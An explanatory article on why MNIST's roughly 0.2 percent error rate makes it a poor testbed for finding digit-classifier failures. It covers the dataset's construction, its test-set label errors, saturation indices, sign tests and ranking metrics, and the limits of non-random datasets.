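# Why near-saturated MNIST accuracy makes it a weak testbed for finding classifier failures, and what researchers use instead

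## MNIST, its error rates and what a failure search is

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Since the 1990s, researchers have used it to test classifiers, which are programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list, here the digits 0 to 9. Researchers usually train a classifier on 60,000 of the images and count its mistakes on the other 10,000. The best classifiers now make about 20 mistakes, an error rate of 0.2 percent.

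The 0.2 percent error rate was measured on 10,000 particular images, and it applies only to images that resemble them. MNIST therefore gives researchers very few mistakes to study, and little information about how a classifier handles digits that people wrote, scanned or cropped differently.

### How MNIST was made

MNIST's images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected handwritten digits from two groups. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote NIST's intended training set, and 500 high-school students wrote its intended test set. The students' digits were a good deal harder to recognize, and classifiers trained on the employees' digits did much worse on them. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun wanted training and test images of the same kind, so they mixed the two groups' digits to make MNIST.

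The exact steps used to build MNIST were later lost, and *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them. The makers put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a test set, nearly 30,000 images each. They then added digits written by census workers to bring each set to 60,000. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28 frame. Each pixel has a grey value from 0 for background to 255 for full ink, which most software displays as a pale digit on black. Finally, the makers cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because the computers of the time handled the larger set too slowly.

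Yadav and Bottou also traced the digits back to their writers. The first 5,001 test images come from students and the other 4,999 from only 48 census employees. The employees' handwriting is clean, so most of a classifier's few mistakes fall in the students' half. (The dataset's original web page reverses the two halves.) They also found a rounding error that left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test. Few people would notice a half-pixel shift, so a good MNIST score seems to depend quite closely on the training and test images being prepared the same way.

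### What the test error measures

Most modern classifiers compute ten scores for an image, one per digit, which add up to 1. The output is the digit with the highest score, and that highest score is the confidence score. For a hastily written seven the scores might be 0.90 for 7, 0.08 for 1 and next to nothing for the rest, so the classifier outputs 7 with a confidence of 0.90. The test error is the share of test images on which the output differs from the recorded label:

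$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its recorded label and $n$ the number of test images. Each term in the sum is 1 if the classifier's output differs from the recorded label and 0 otherwise. If the hasty seven is labeled 7, it adds nothing to the sum. Twenty mismatches in 10,000 images give an error rate of 0.002.

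The test error estimates the generalization error, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as the error on an endless stream of new examples from the same source as the old ones. With 20 errors the estimate is rough, and the standard formula for a 95 percent interval gives 0.2 percent plus or minus 0.09, or 11 to 29 errors per 10,000. The more serious limit is that the estimate applies only to data from the same source. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), states that there is no good reason to expect the same performance on data from other sources.

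A failure here is an image that the classifier gets wrong and whose correct label people can agree on. For example, a plain 7 with a crossbar that the classifier labels 2 is a failure. A scrawl that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9 is not a failure, whatever the classifier outputs. If the classifier correctly reads a clear 7 that was recorded as a 1, the mistake is in the label. All three cases can count as test errors, so the number of test errors can exceed the number of failures.

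A failure search is any procedure that looks for failures. It can rank existing images by how likely they are to be failures, alter images (by tilting a seven or thickening its strokes, for example) or generate new ones from scratch. The simplest search sorts images by confidence score and has a person check them, starting with the lowest. This can work well. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports a traffic-sign classifier that got 68 of 12,569 test images wrong, or 0.54 percent. Setting aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest confidence reduced the error rate on the rest to 0.24 percent. Those 126 or so images therefore contained roughly 38 of the 68 errors, while a random sample of the same size would contain fewer than one on average.

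### The fall in the error rate

LeCun kept a public list of MNIST results for several years, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reprints it as it stood in February 1999. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, was at the bottom, misclassifying 12 percent of the test digits. LeNet-5, from the 1998 paper that introduced MNIST to most researchers, was near the top. It is a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters across the image, and it misclassified 0.8 percent with the help of artificially distorted training digits.

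By 2012 the error rate on MNIST had fallen to 0.23 percent. Cireşan and colleagues reached it with an ensemble of 35 convolutional networks whose predictions they averaged. They trained most of the networks on digits stretched or squeezed to a set width. The networks averaged 0.44 percent error individually, so combining them removed about half of the mistakes. The result came close to an older estimate of human error on the same digits, about 0.2 percent.

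The later records came from larger and more varied ensembles. Loquercio, Della Torre and Buscema (2017) reached an error rate of 0.17 percent in *Computational Eco-Systems for Handwritten Digits Recognition*. They trained seven convolutional networks, used the internal features of four of them to train 50 simpler classifiers, and combined 11 of the 57 by a weighted vote. Their paper presents this as the first system to beat human performance; it misclassified three fewer images than the human estimate. In *MNIST-NET10*, Tabik, Alvear-Sandoval and colleagues (2020) merged two ensembles and reached 0.10 ± 0.02 percent across ten runs.

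The lowest widely cited figure, 0.09 percent or nine errors, comes from An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. They trained 30 networks of each of three designs and kept the version of each network with the best test accuracy. They then combined these networks in threes by voting, picked the ten trios of each design with the best test accuracy, and combined one trio of each design in a second vote. The best combination made nine errors. The selected combinations averaged about 14 errors, randomly chosen ones about 19, and single networks a little over 30. Because the test labels guided the selection at several points, nine errors is a lucky result from many attempts, and about 20 is a fairer estimate for a strong ensemble.

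*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, a 2007 survey of MNIST methods, already warned that researchers who tune a classifier on the test images will report error rates that are too optimistic. Yadav and Bottou could measure this effect because they had also reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers left out, which almost nobody had used. Every classifier they tried did slightly worse on these digits, though the order of the classifiers hardly changed. The error rate of their best classifier rose from 0.24 percent on the standard test set to 0.32 percent, and that of ResNet-18, a common modern network, rose from 0.41 to 0.51 percent. Twenty-five years of reuse had made the scores slightly too optimistic but not meaningless, and Yadav and Bottou concluded that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than an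 overused test set.

### Headroom and saturation

Headroom is the gap between a classifier's present accuracy and the best accuracy the labels allow. Suppose a classifier gets 20 digits wrong, and 8 of them are either clear digits with a wrong label or scrawls with no single right answer. The headroom is then 12 images, and a classifier that gains more than that has learned to reproduce labeling mistakes. *EMNIST* (2017), the paper that introduced a larger set of handwritten letters and digits, puts the point where MNIST's own labels come into question at about 99.7 percent accuracy. Ordinary single networks already reach that accuracy.

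A saturated benchmark is one on which the best models score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both conditions. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated instead, since a better kind of model may yet pull ahead. They also offer an index. Take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$, divide the difference by its standard error, and compute

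$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

Values near 1 mean that the differences among the top five results are within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. MNIST was not among the 60, but the index can be calculated for it too. The five best ensembles that Tabik and colleagues list, including their own, have errors of 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21 percent, which gives an index of about 0.96, well within the "very high" band.

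That value depends on the index using the square root of the test set's size, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating but treats MNIST's 10,000 images as if they were 100. With the full 10,000, the index drops to about 0.02, because the best and fifth-best ensembles are then two standard errors apart. The evidence that the first and fifth entries are indistinguishable is therefore weaker than 0.96 implies. Neighbouring entries differ by only a few images and are harder to tell apart. Room for improvement is limited either way, because no classifier can improve on ten errors by more than ten images.

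### Three uses of a dataset

People use datasets like MNIST to rank models, to find a particular model's failures, or to compare failure-search methods. Saturation harms each use in a different way.

When the aim is to rank models, the harm is ties. Two classifiers that take the same test can be compared on the images where only one of them is wrong, which is much more sensitive than comparing two error rates. Yadav and Bottou give the rule: the first classifier is worse, with 95 percent confidence, if

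$$n_{12} - n_{21} \geq 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

where $n_{12}$ counts the images that only the first gets wrong and $n_{21}$ those that only the second gets wrong. In their example the classifiers make 200 and 170 errors, with 40 and 10 of these unshared. The difference is 30 and the threshold 12, so the second is clearly better. Now divide everything by ten, which brings the example to where MNIST is today: 20 errors against 17, with 4 and 1 unshared. The difference is 3 and the threshold 3.8. The improvement is just as large in proportion, and the test can no longer detect it.

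MNIST's test set yields too few errors to be much use for finding one model's failures. A team that has built a digit classifier for bank cheques, for example, will find only about 20 errors there, and some of those won't be real failures. One person can look through them in a few minutes without a search method. To find the classifier's other errors, the team has to alter digits or generate new ones, then check that a tilted or generated seven, for instance, is still a seven.

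Comparing search methods is the most demanding use of a dataset. Suppose one method ranks digits by confidence and another by how unlike the training digits they look. To compare them, a researcher runs both on the same classifier and counts the failures near the top of each list. With at most 20 failures in the test set, a lead of two or three can easily be luck. Failures may be plentiful outside the test set, but nobody knows how many there are, so researchers can't calculate what share a method has found.

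An easy way to get more errors is to use a worse classifier. The linear one from 1999 gets 1,200 test digits wrong, which is enough to compare two search methods. But a method that is good at finding a linear classifier's errors may not be good at finding the rarer errors of a modern network. Using a worse classifier also doesn't help the team with the cheque reader, which cares only about its own model.

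The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for present-day work, since many convolutional designs easily reach error rates below 0.5 percent. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats it more as a quick check that the code works than as a benchmark. That is a reasonable use in failure search too. If a search cannot find digits that the classifier is already known to misread, it probably has a bug, and MNIST is small enough to show this quickly.

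The dataset is also very easy to load from almost any programming language, which *EMNIST* gives as a likely reason for its popularity. Convenience may explain many choices of MNIST, since papers often don't discuss in any detail why it suits the model they evaluate, according to *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a position paper on standard datasets. In a paper on failure search, that discussion would have to cover which of the three uses was intended and how many failures the classifier had left to find.

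## What the last 20 test errors consist of

A strong MNIST classifier's predictions differ from the recorded labels on about 20 test images. Someone has to look at each image to tell whether the classifier failed, the label is wrong, or the image has no clear label.

Cireşan and colleagues printed all 23 errors of their 2012 ensemble, each with its recorded label and the classifier's two highest-scoring digits. They noted that many of the images have broken or strange strokes, or wrong labels. In 20 of the 23 cases, the classifier's second choice was the recorded label. This could happen with, for example, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 or a fairly clear 9 that was recorded as a 4, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the classifier or the label is wrong.

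To find which of the last 20 errors are classifier failures, researchers can show each image to several people, without the recorded label or the classifier's output, and ask which digit they see. If most see the recorded digit, the classifier failed. If most see another digit, the label is wrong. If they disagree with no majority, the image has no single correct label.

Auditing only the errors misses some wrong labels. If a clear 9 is labeled 4 and the classifier also outputs 4, the test counts the answer as correct and reviewers never see the image. Finding such cases requires checking all 10,000 test labels.

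### How confident learning finds wrong labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people need to check only those. The method requires only the recorded labels and a classifier's scores for each image.

The scores have to come from a classifier that did not train on the image being scored, because a network that trained on a mislabeled 9 may have memorized the wrong label. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which researchers split the images into parts, train on all parts but one, score the part left out, and repeat until every image has scores.

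Next, the method sets a threshold for each digit. The threshold $t_j$ for digit $j$ is the average score for $j$ among the images recorded as $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of images labeled $j$, and $\hat{p}(j; x)$ is the classifier's score for $j$ on image $x$. If a classifier is overconfident about nines, the threshold for 9 is correspondingly higher.

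The method then counts images with suspect labels. Suppose the thresholds for 4 and 9 are both 0.97. If an image labeled 4 scores 0.98 for 9, it passes the threshold for 9, and the method counts it as a probable 9 labeled 4. An image that scores 0.60 for 9 and 0.35 for 4 passes neither threshold, so the method does not count it. If an image passes several thresholds, the method picks the class with the highest score.

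Rescaling these counts to match the number of images recorded as each digit gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If the estimate is 1 percent of 10,000 images, the method flags the 100 images with the lowest margins. An image's margin is the score for its recorded label minus the highest score for any other digit.

*Confident Learning* includes a proof that its method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the classifier's scores are accurate enough and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true digit. MNIST meets the second condition only roughly. Its writers copied digits from a form, and the recorded label is the digit the form asked for. A label can therefore be wrong because the writer copied the wrong digit, or because the writer's 4 came out looking like a 9. The second kind of error depends on the individual handwriting sample, so people still have to check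 what the method flags.

The same paper applied the method to MNIST's 60,000 training images and found several blatant label errors, though most researchers had assumed there were none.

### The 15 label errors in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets, including MNIST's test set, for wrong labels. For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional layers, and confident learning flagged 100 of the 10,000 test images.

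Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed each flagged image. They saw it beside clear examples of two digits, the recorded one and the one the network predicted, and could choose either, both or neither. The recorded label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

| Workers' verdict | Flagged images |
|---|---|
| At least three chose the recorded digit | 85 |
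| Most chose the network's digit instead | 10 |
| Most chose neither digit | 3 |
| No majority for any answer | 2 |

The last three rows make up the 15 label errors, or 0.15 percent of the test set, the lowest rate among the ten datasets. Only ten of the 15 have a clear alternative label. The three "neither" images may be unreadable, or they may clearly show a third digit that the workers could not choose.

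On average across the ten datasets, workers confirmed that about half of the labels flagged by confident learning were wrong, but on MNIST they confirmed only 15 in 100. This is probably because MNIST has so few wrong labels that when a small network confidently predicts a different label, the network is usually wrong. One flagged image that the workers judged correctly labeled is probably a badly drawn 5.

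Confident learning can therefore also be used to find classifier failures. It ranks images by how strongly a classifier's predictions conflict with their labels, and a person then decides whether the prediction or the label is right. Someone looking for that network's failures would start with the 85 rather than the 15 used to clean the labels. Not all of the 85 will be failures, because a label survived even when two of the five workers rejected it.

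The figure of 15 could be too low, since nobody in the study checked the 9,900 images that the method did not flag. When experts checked a sample of unflagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found many more label errors. The count of ten "clear" corrections could also be slightly too high, since the workers on ImageNet accepted the network's suggestion more often than experts did, and the experts more often chose neither label.

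Both doubts would be cheap to resolve. Northcutt and colleagues paid $7.20 an hour and allowed five seconds per image, so five opinions on each of the 100 flagged digits cost about $5. At the same rate, five opinions on every digit in the test set would cost about $500.

### Fifteen wrong labels beside 20 errors

If a classifier with 20 errors disagreed with all 15 of these labels, only five of its errors could be failures. More could be failures if it output the recorded label on some of the 15, either by luck or because the image is ambiguous. From the list alone, the number of failures could be anywhere from 5 to 20, and only an audit of that classifier's own errors can narrow the range.

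The list also gives a rough ceiling on test accuracy. A reader who always gave the majority's answer would make 10 to 15 errors, because they would disagree with the recorded label on the ten images with a clear alternative and perhaps on some of the other five. A classifier with 20 errors can therefore improve by only 5 to 10 images before it matches that reader.

The record of nine errors is better than the perfect reader's score. A classifier with nine errors can disagree with at most nine of the 15 labels that the workers did not accept, so it must reproduce at least six of them. Up to five of those could belong to the images without a clear alternative, but at least one must belong to an image that most workers read as a different digit.

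This may be partly because An and colleagues used the test labels to choose their record ensemble, which rewards a network as much for matching a wrong label as for reading a difficult digit. But the recorded label is the digit the writer meant to write, and a network might also detect traces of that intention, such as the order or angle of the strokes, that a worker misses in five seconds. Either way, a drop from 15 errors to nine is very weak evidence that a classifier reads digits better.

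Northcutt and colleagues found a related effect on ImageNet when they ranked 34 networks on the 1,428 images whose labels the workers had corrected, once by the original labels and once by the corrected ones. The network ranked first on the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the network ranked last came first. They suggest that larger networks learn the labelers' habits along with the task. The comparison is probably somewhat biased toward networks that tend to agree with ResNet-50, because all the corrected labels began as that network's guesses. Nobody seems to have run the same test on MNIST, where ten corrected images would be too few to rank networks.

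### How far the errors of different classifiers overlap

The "last 20 errors" are a different set of images for each classifier. The best evidence for this, old but unusually complete, comes from *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, which compares the errors of four of the best classifiers of its time. The classifiers made 63, 56, 54 and 42 errors. One was a convolutional network, one was a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible gap), and two compared each digit with stored examples.

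The four classifiers made 215 errors between them, on 127 different images. All four misclassified only eight of these images. Of the 127, 27 are labeled 9 and only four are labeled 0, so the difficulty is concentrated in certain digits. According to the paper, some of the images can't be told apart by eye, such as certain threes and fives or fours and nines. It describes one image, misclassified by all four, that is labeled 9 but that a sensible reader might call a 4.

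If only eight test images were misclassified by all four classifiers, then for at least seven of the 15 mislabeled images, at least one classifier output the recorded label. Classifiers were therefore already reproducing doubtful labels before error rates fell to 0.09 percent.

Ensembles work so well on MNIST because the overlap between classifiers' errors is limited. A majority vote of the four classifiers, with ties going to the convolutional network, would have made 35 errors, seven fewer than the best of them alone. The limited overlap also makes one model's failures a poor guide to another's, so a team that audits 20 errors and then retrains its network will have to audit again.

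The overlap is probably larger among today's classifiers. Wrong labels and unreadable digits stay in the test set as classifiers improve, so they should account for a growing share of the remaining errors. None of the work described so far measures this for classifiers with 20 errors.

### What a difference of a few errors means

Even before an audit, a count of 20 errors is imprecise. An exact calculation, which is more reliable for small counts than the standard formula, gives a 95 percent interval of 12 to 31 errors, or about 0.12 to 0.31 percent. Totals of 17 and 23 both fall within that range, so they alone do not show which of two classifiers is better.

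Comparing two classifiers image by image on the same test set is more sensitive than testing them on separate sets, where one might get more hard-to-read digits by chance. How much it helps depends on how many errors the two classifiers share.

The strength of the evidence that the two classifiers differ depends on how many of the 17 and 23 errors they share. If they share none, there are 40 images on which one classifier is right and the other wrong, split 23 to 17. Forty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided, in that direction, about one time in five, so this isn't good evidence of a difference. If all 17 errors are also among the 23, only six images separate the classifiers, and the one with 17 errors gets all six right. Six heads in a row happen one time in 64, so this is good evidence of a difference.

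To reach the usual 95 percent confidence, the two classifiers would have to share at least 16 of the 17 errors. Yadav and Bottou's rule would require only 14, because it relies on an approximation that gets worse as the counts shrink. The four older classifiers overlapped so little that sharing 16 of 17 errors seems unlikely.

The same comparison of four classifiers shows in real data that a small gap between two classifiers is more reliable when they share many errors. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original and counts how often one classifier beats the other. The majority vote made seven fewer errors than the convolutional network and beat it in 94 percent of the draws. The two classifiers based on stored examples differed by nine errors, yet the better one won in only 85 percent. The vote often followed the network, so the two shared many errors,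 and most of the remaining differences favored the vote.

Comparing classifiers on the same images also makes conclusions more reliable when researchers reuse a test set. Each extra comparison is another chance for a lucky result, so each one needs stronger evidence. In Yadav and Bottou's example of 200 errors against 170, the conclusion would still hold if it were one of about 4,500 comparisons, while the six-to-nothing result above would hold for one of three.

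### Why the saturation index gives two answers

Worked out for the five ensembles that Tabik and colleagues list, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.96 with the default effective test size and about 0.02 with all 10,000 images. The two answers come from the uncertainty in the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, which is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

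where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, $n$ is the number of test images and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The default is 0.5.

The nine-error record was not among those five ensembles. Five published results that include it have error rates of 0.09, 0.17, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.23 percent, a gap of 0.14 percentage points between first and fifth. With the default effective size of 100, the uncertainty is 0.57 points, four times the gap, and the index is about 0.94. With all 10,000 images, the uncertainty is 0.057 points, so the gap is two and a half times the uncertainty and the index is about 0.002.

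On the paper's five-step scale, the first value means "very high" saturation and the second "very low". The index is very sensitive because it squares the ratio of gap to uncertainty and then takes an exponential. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the default to the full test size on their own 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same step. The index is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks than to judging a single one.

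For MNIST alone, the full test size of 10,000 images is the more natural choice, but the low index value then depends heavily on one result. Replacing the nine-error record with 0.19 percent, the average for An and colleagues' randomly chosen ensembles, makes 0.17 percent the best of the five scores and raises the index from 0.002 to about 0.41, which is "moderate". So most of the apparent separation at the top comes from an ensemble that was selected with the help of the test labels.

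The index also has no independent measure of the ceiling, so it uses the best observed score. The label audit gives a more direct measure for MNIST. A perfect reader would make 10 to 15 errors, and the best published result already has fewer.

### The 50,000 lost test digits

All of these problems come from having so few errors, and more test digits of the same kind would ease them. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 lost digits of this kind and released them with the rest of their reconstruction as QMNIST. To check their work, they also rebuilt the 10,000 official test digits. Error rates on the rebuilt digits differed from those on the originals by at most 0.01 percentage points.

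| Classifier, trained on MNIST | Error on official test set (%) | Error on the 50,000 lost digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Simple neural network, 800 hidden units | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best ensemble tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The error rates rose by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. The ensemble's increase was small in absolute terms but raised its error rate by a third. Among the ten classifiers for which Yadav and Bottou list figures, only two neighboring pairs swapped ranks, with ResNet-18 moving ahead of VGG-11 and another convolutional network moving ahead of LeNet-5. Settings that researchers might tune on the test set mostly carried over too. The nearest-neighbor method and the support vector machine did best on the lost digits with the same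 settings that were best on the official test set.

Differences between the writers, as well as overuse of the official test digits, could have contributed to the rise. High-school students wrote about half of the images in both sets, so they do not explain it. Only 48 census employees wrote the other half of the official test set, while about 250 probably wrote the employees' digits in the lost part. If those 48 happened to write more neatly than their colleagues, every classifier would do worse on the lost digits even without any overuse. The nearest-neighbor method's error rate also rose, even though the method has very little to tune.

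For an audit, the number of errors matters more than the cause of the rise. The best ensemble makes about 24 errors on the official test set and about 160 on the lost digits. Some of those 160 will be wrong labels too. Northcutt and colleagues checked only the official 10,000 digits, but if the 50,000 lost digits are mislabeled at the same rate, about 75 of them have wrong labels.

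## How the error rate limits what a search can find

If a share $p$ of the images are failures, finding one by random search takes $1/p$ images on average. That is 500 images at MNIST's error rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 20 at an error rate of 5 percent. If 15 of MNIST's 20 errors are label errors, only 0.05 percent of the images are failures, and finding one takes 2,000 images.

If a classifier's error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no failure in $n$ random images is $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, a person who checks 500 images has a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. They would need to check about 1,500 images to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

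MNIST's test set is already labeled, so a program can list every error at once with no further labeling cost. The cost matters for unlabeled images, such as new digits on a bank's cheques. At the rate Northcutt and colleagues paid, having five people label an image costs about five cents, so finding one failure would cost about $25 at a 0.2 percent error rate and $1 at 5 percent. Other images cost more to label. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives medical diagnosis as a field where labeling takes specialist knowledge.

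### The cap on ranking scores

A common score for a search that ranks images is precision, the share of checked images that turn out to be failures. For a set with $F$ failures and a person who checks $k$ images, a perfect ranking reaches a precision of

$$\frac{\min(k, F)}{k}$$

If a classifier makes 20 errors and a perfect search checks 100 images, the search has a precision of 20 percent. If only five of those errors are real failures, its precision is 5 percent. The same search would reach 100 percent on a classifier with an error rate of 5 percent, so low precision on MNIST may mean only that there were few failures to find.

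Li and colleagues correct for this with test-relative coverage, which divides the number of failures found by $k$ or $F$, whichever is smaller. A search that finds 12 of 20 failures in its first 100 images has a precision of 12 percent but a test-relative coverage of 60 percent. The correction makes scores comparable across datasets but doesn't make them steadier, because each failure still moves the score by 5 percentage points when there are 20 failures and by 20 points when there are only five.

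Their other score, the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), covers the whole ranking:

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $M$ the number of errors and $T_i$ the position of the $i$-th error in the list. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores $1 - M/2N$, or 0.999 for 20 errors in 10,000. But with 20 errors a random order can easily score from 0.37 to 0.63, so a search that scores 0.60 may be no better than a random order.

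Li and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving MNIST out. They tested their search on four image datasets with classifiers that were 80 to 95 percent accurate. One was Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format, on which their classifier made 753 errors. With that many errors, nearly all random orders score between 0.48 and 0.52. Their method scored 0.87, and a plain ranking by confidence scored 0.84. With 20 errors, a gap of 0.03 would probably be impossible to tell from luck.

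### Comparing two searches on 20 failures

Suppose one search finds 12 of the 20 failures and another finds the other 8. A sign test, the coin-toss comparison used for two classifiers, can also compare these searches. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time (a p-value of about 0.5), so the result doesn't show which is better.

The 20 failures would have to split at least 15 to 5 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. If only five of the errors are real failures, no split can pass, because even five to zero happens by chance one time in 16.

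With more failures, the same advantage would be detectable. A 60–40 split of 200 failures has a p-value of about 0.006, and the same split of the roughly 160 errors that Yadav and Bottou's best ensemble makes on the 50,000 lost digits has a p-value of about 0.014. But wrong labels could make the advantage undetectable again. If 75 of the 160 are label errors, the other 85 would split 51 to 34, and the p-value would rise to about 0.08.

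A researcher could also train ten networks and pool their failures. This would help less than the number of failures implies, because the sign test assumes that failures are independent and the networks would misread many of the same images.

*What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) considers handwriting classifiers with an error rate of about 1 percent and a test set of 10,000 characters. It shows that, with 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one, and a 30 percent relative difference between two classifiers' error rates is real. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate makes about 100 errors on that test set. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, it would take 50,000 digits to get 100 errors, five times as many as MNIST's test set has.

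### Groups of images that the average hides

An error rate is an average, so a small group of images hardly affects it. If a group makes up a share $g$ of the inputs and the classifier misclassifies a share $e$ of the group, the group adds $g \times e$ to the error rate.

Take a style of 7 that makes up 0.01 percent of all digits and that the classifier always misreads. It adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, or one error in 10,000. The chance that a random test set of 10,000 images contains no example of it is

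$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

There is also a 37 percent chance that the test set contains exactly one example, which would look like any other odd error. The chance of two or more, the minimum needed to notice a pattern, is only 26 percent. Yet a bank that reads a million digits a day would see this kind of 7 about 100 times a day and misread it every time.

A low error rate can also hide failures on larger groups. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, give the example of a classifier with an error rate of about 1 percent, used where 5 percent is acceptable. If a minority group makes up 1 percent of the population, all of the classifier's errors could fall on that group, and it could be wrong about every member. Similarly, an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 0.2 percent could misread every member of a group that makes up 0.2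 percent of digits. Such a group would have about 20 images in the test set, so a person reading the errors would probably notice it.

The 37 percent figure assumes that the test images are independent, but MNIST's test images are not, because each person wrote many of them. Only 48 census employees wrote 4,999 of the test digits. If one person in 100 has an unusual habit, such as an open loop on the 9, there is a 62 percent chance that none of the 48 has it. With 4,999 different writers, the habit would almost certainly appear. Guyon and colleagues' guarantee also requires independent characters, and they suggest 100 characters from each of 100 writers.

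If the test set contains no images from a group, ranking its images cannot reveal that group. A researcher then has to collect, alter or generate other images, or use a dataset with a deliberately planted group.

### What a clean result proves

If a classifier makes no errors on $n$ random images, its true error rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. So with 95 percent confidence, the error rate is below about $3/n$, a bound known as the rule of three.

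A perfect score on MNIST's 10,000 test images would therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent on digits from the same source. For small groups the limit is much weaker. If the test set had 20 sevens with a crossbar and the classifier read them all correctly, it could still misread up to about 14 percent of such sevens. (The rule gives 15 percent, but it is slightly too high for small samples.)

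Safety standards can require much lower error rates. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an international scale for safety equipment whose strictest level allows one failure in 10,000 uses. To show that it meets this level, a classifier would have to read 30,000 random images without an error. To show a rate of one failure in a billion images, it would have to read three billion without an error.

The rule applies only to randomly selected images. Finding no failures among a search's 100 top-ranked images doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3 percent, because those images weren't selected at random and the search may have ranked them badly.

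### Why a bigger dataset may not help

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that more images would not solve the problem, despite what the calculations so far suggest, because almost no image dataset is a random sample. Collectors take images that are easy to find, and those may be easier or harder to classify than the rest.

They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

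$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images that the classifier could ever be given, $n$ is the number in the dataset, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much correctness varies from image to image. The important term is $\rho$, the correlation between an image being in the dataset and the classifier getting it right. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero. Without it, nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the dataset alone, because that requires knowing how the classifier does on images outside it.

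If nothing is known about the correlation $\rho$ and the dataset holds less than half of all possible images, the best guaranteed limit on the squared error is about $\sigma^2$, regardless of $n$. In one example, Goldman and Tsotsos assume a correlation of 0.1 and a dataset containing half of all possible images. The measured accuracy could then typically be off by as much as 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images.

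This limit is a worst case. A dataset's size alone does not guarantee that it is representative, but a real dataset can still be fairly representative. The 5-point figure also uses the largest possible $\sigma^2$, which occurs when a classifier is right half the time. For a classifier that is right 99.8 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.45 points, which is still more than twice the 0.2-point error rate being measured.

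Random samples are sometimes possible in a narrow setting. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year, which works if its X-rays change little from year to year. A bank could likewise draw a random sample of its own cheques. A few thousand digits from those cheques would probably be more informative for the team that built the bank's cheque reader than a much larger set from elsewhere.

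### Random sampling as the baseline

When errors are common, random sampling also finds many of them. If a classifier mislabels 30 percent of images, a search that finds 60 failures in 200 images has done no better than chance.

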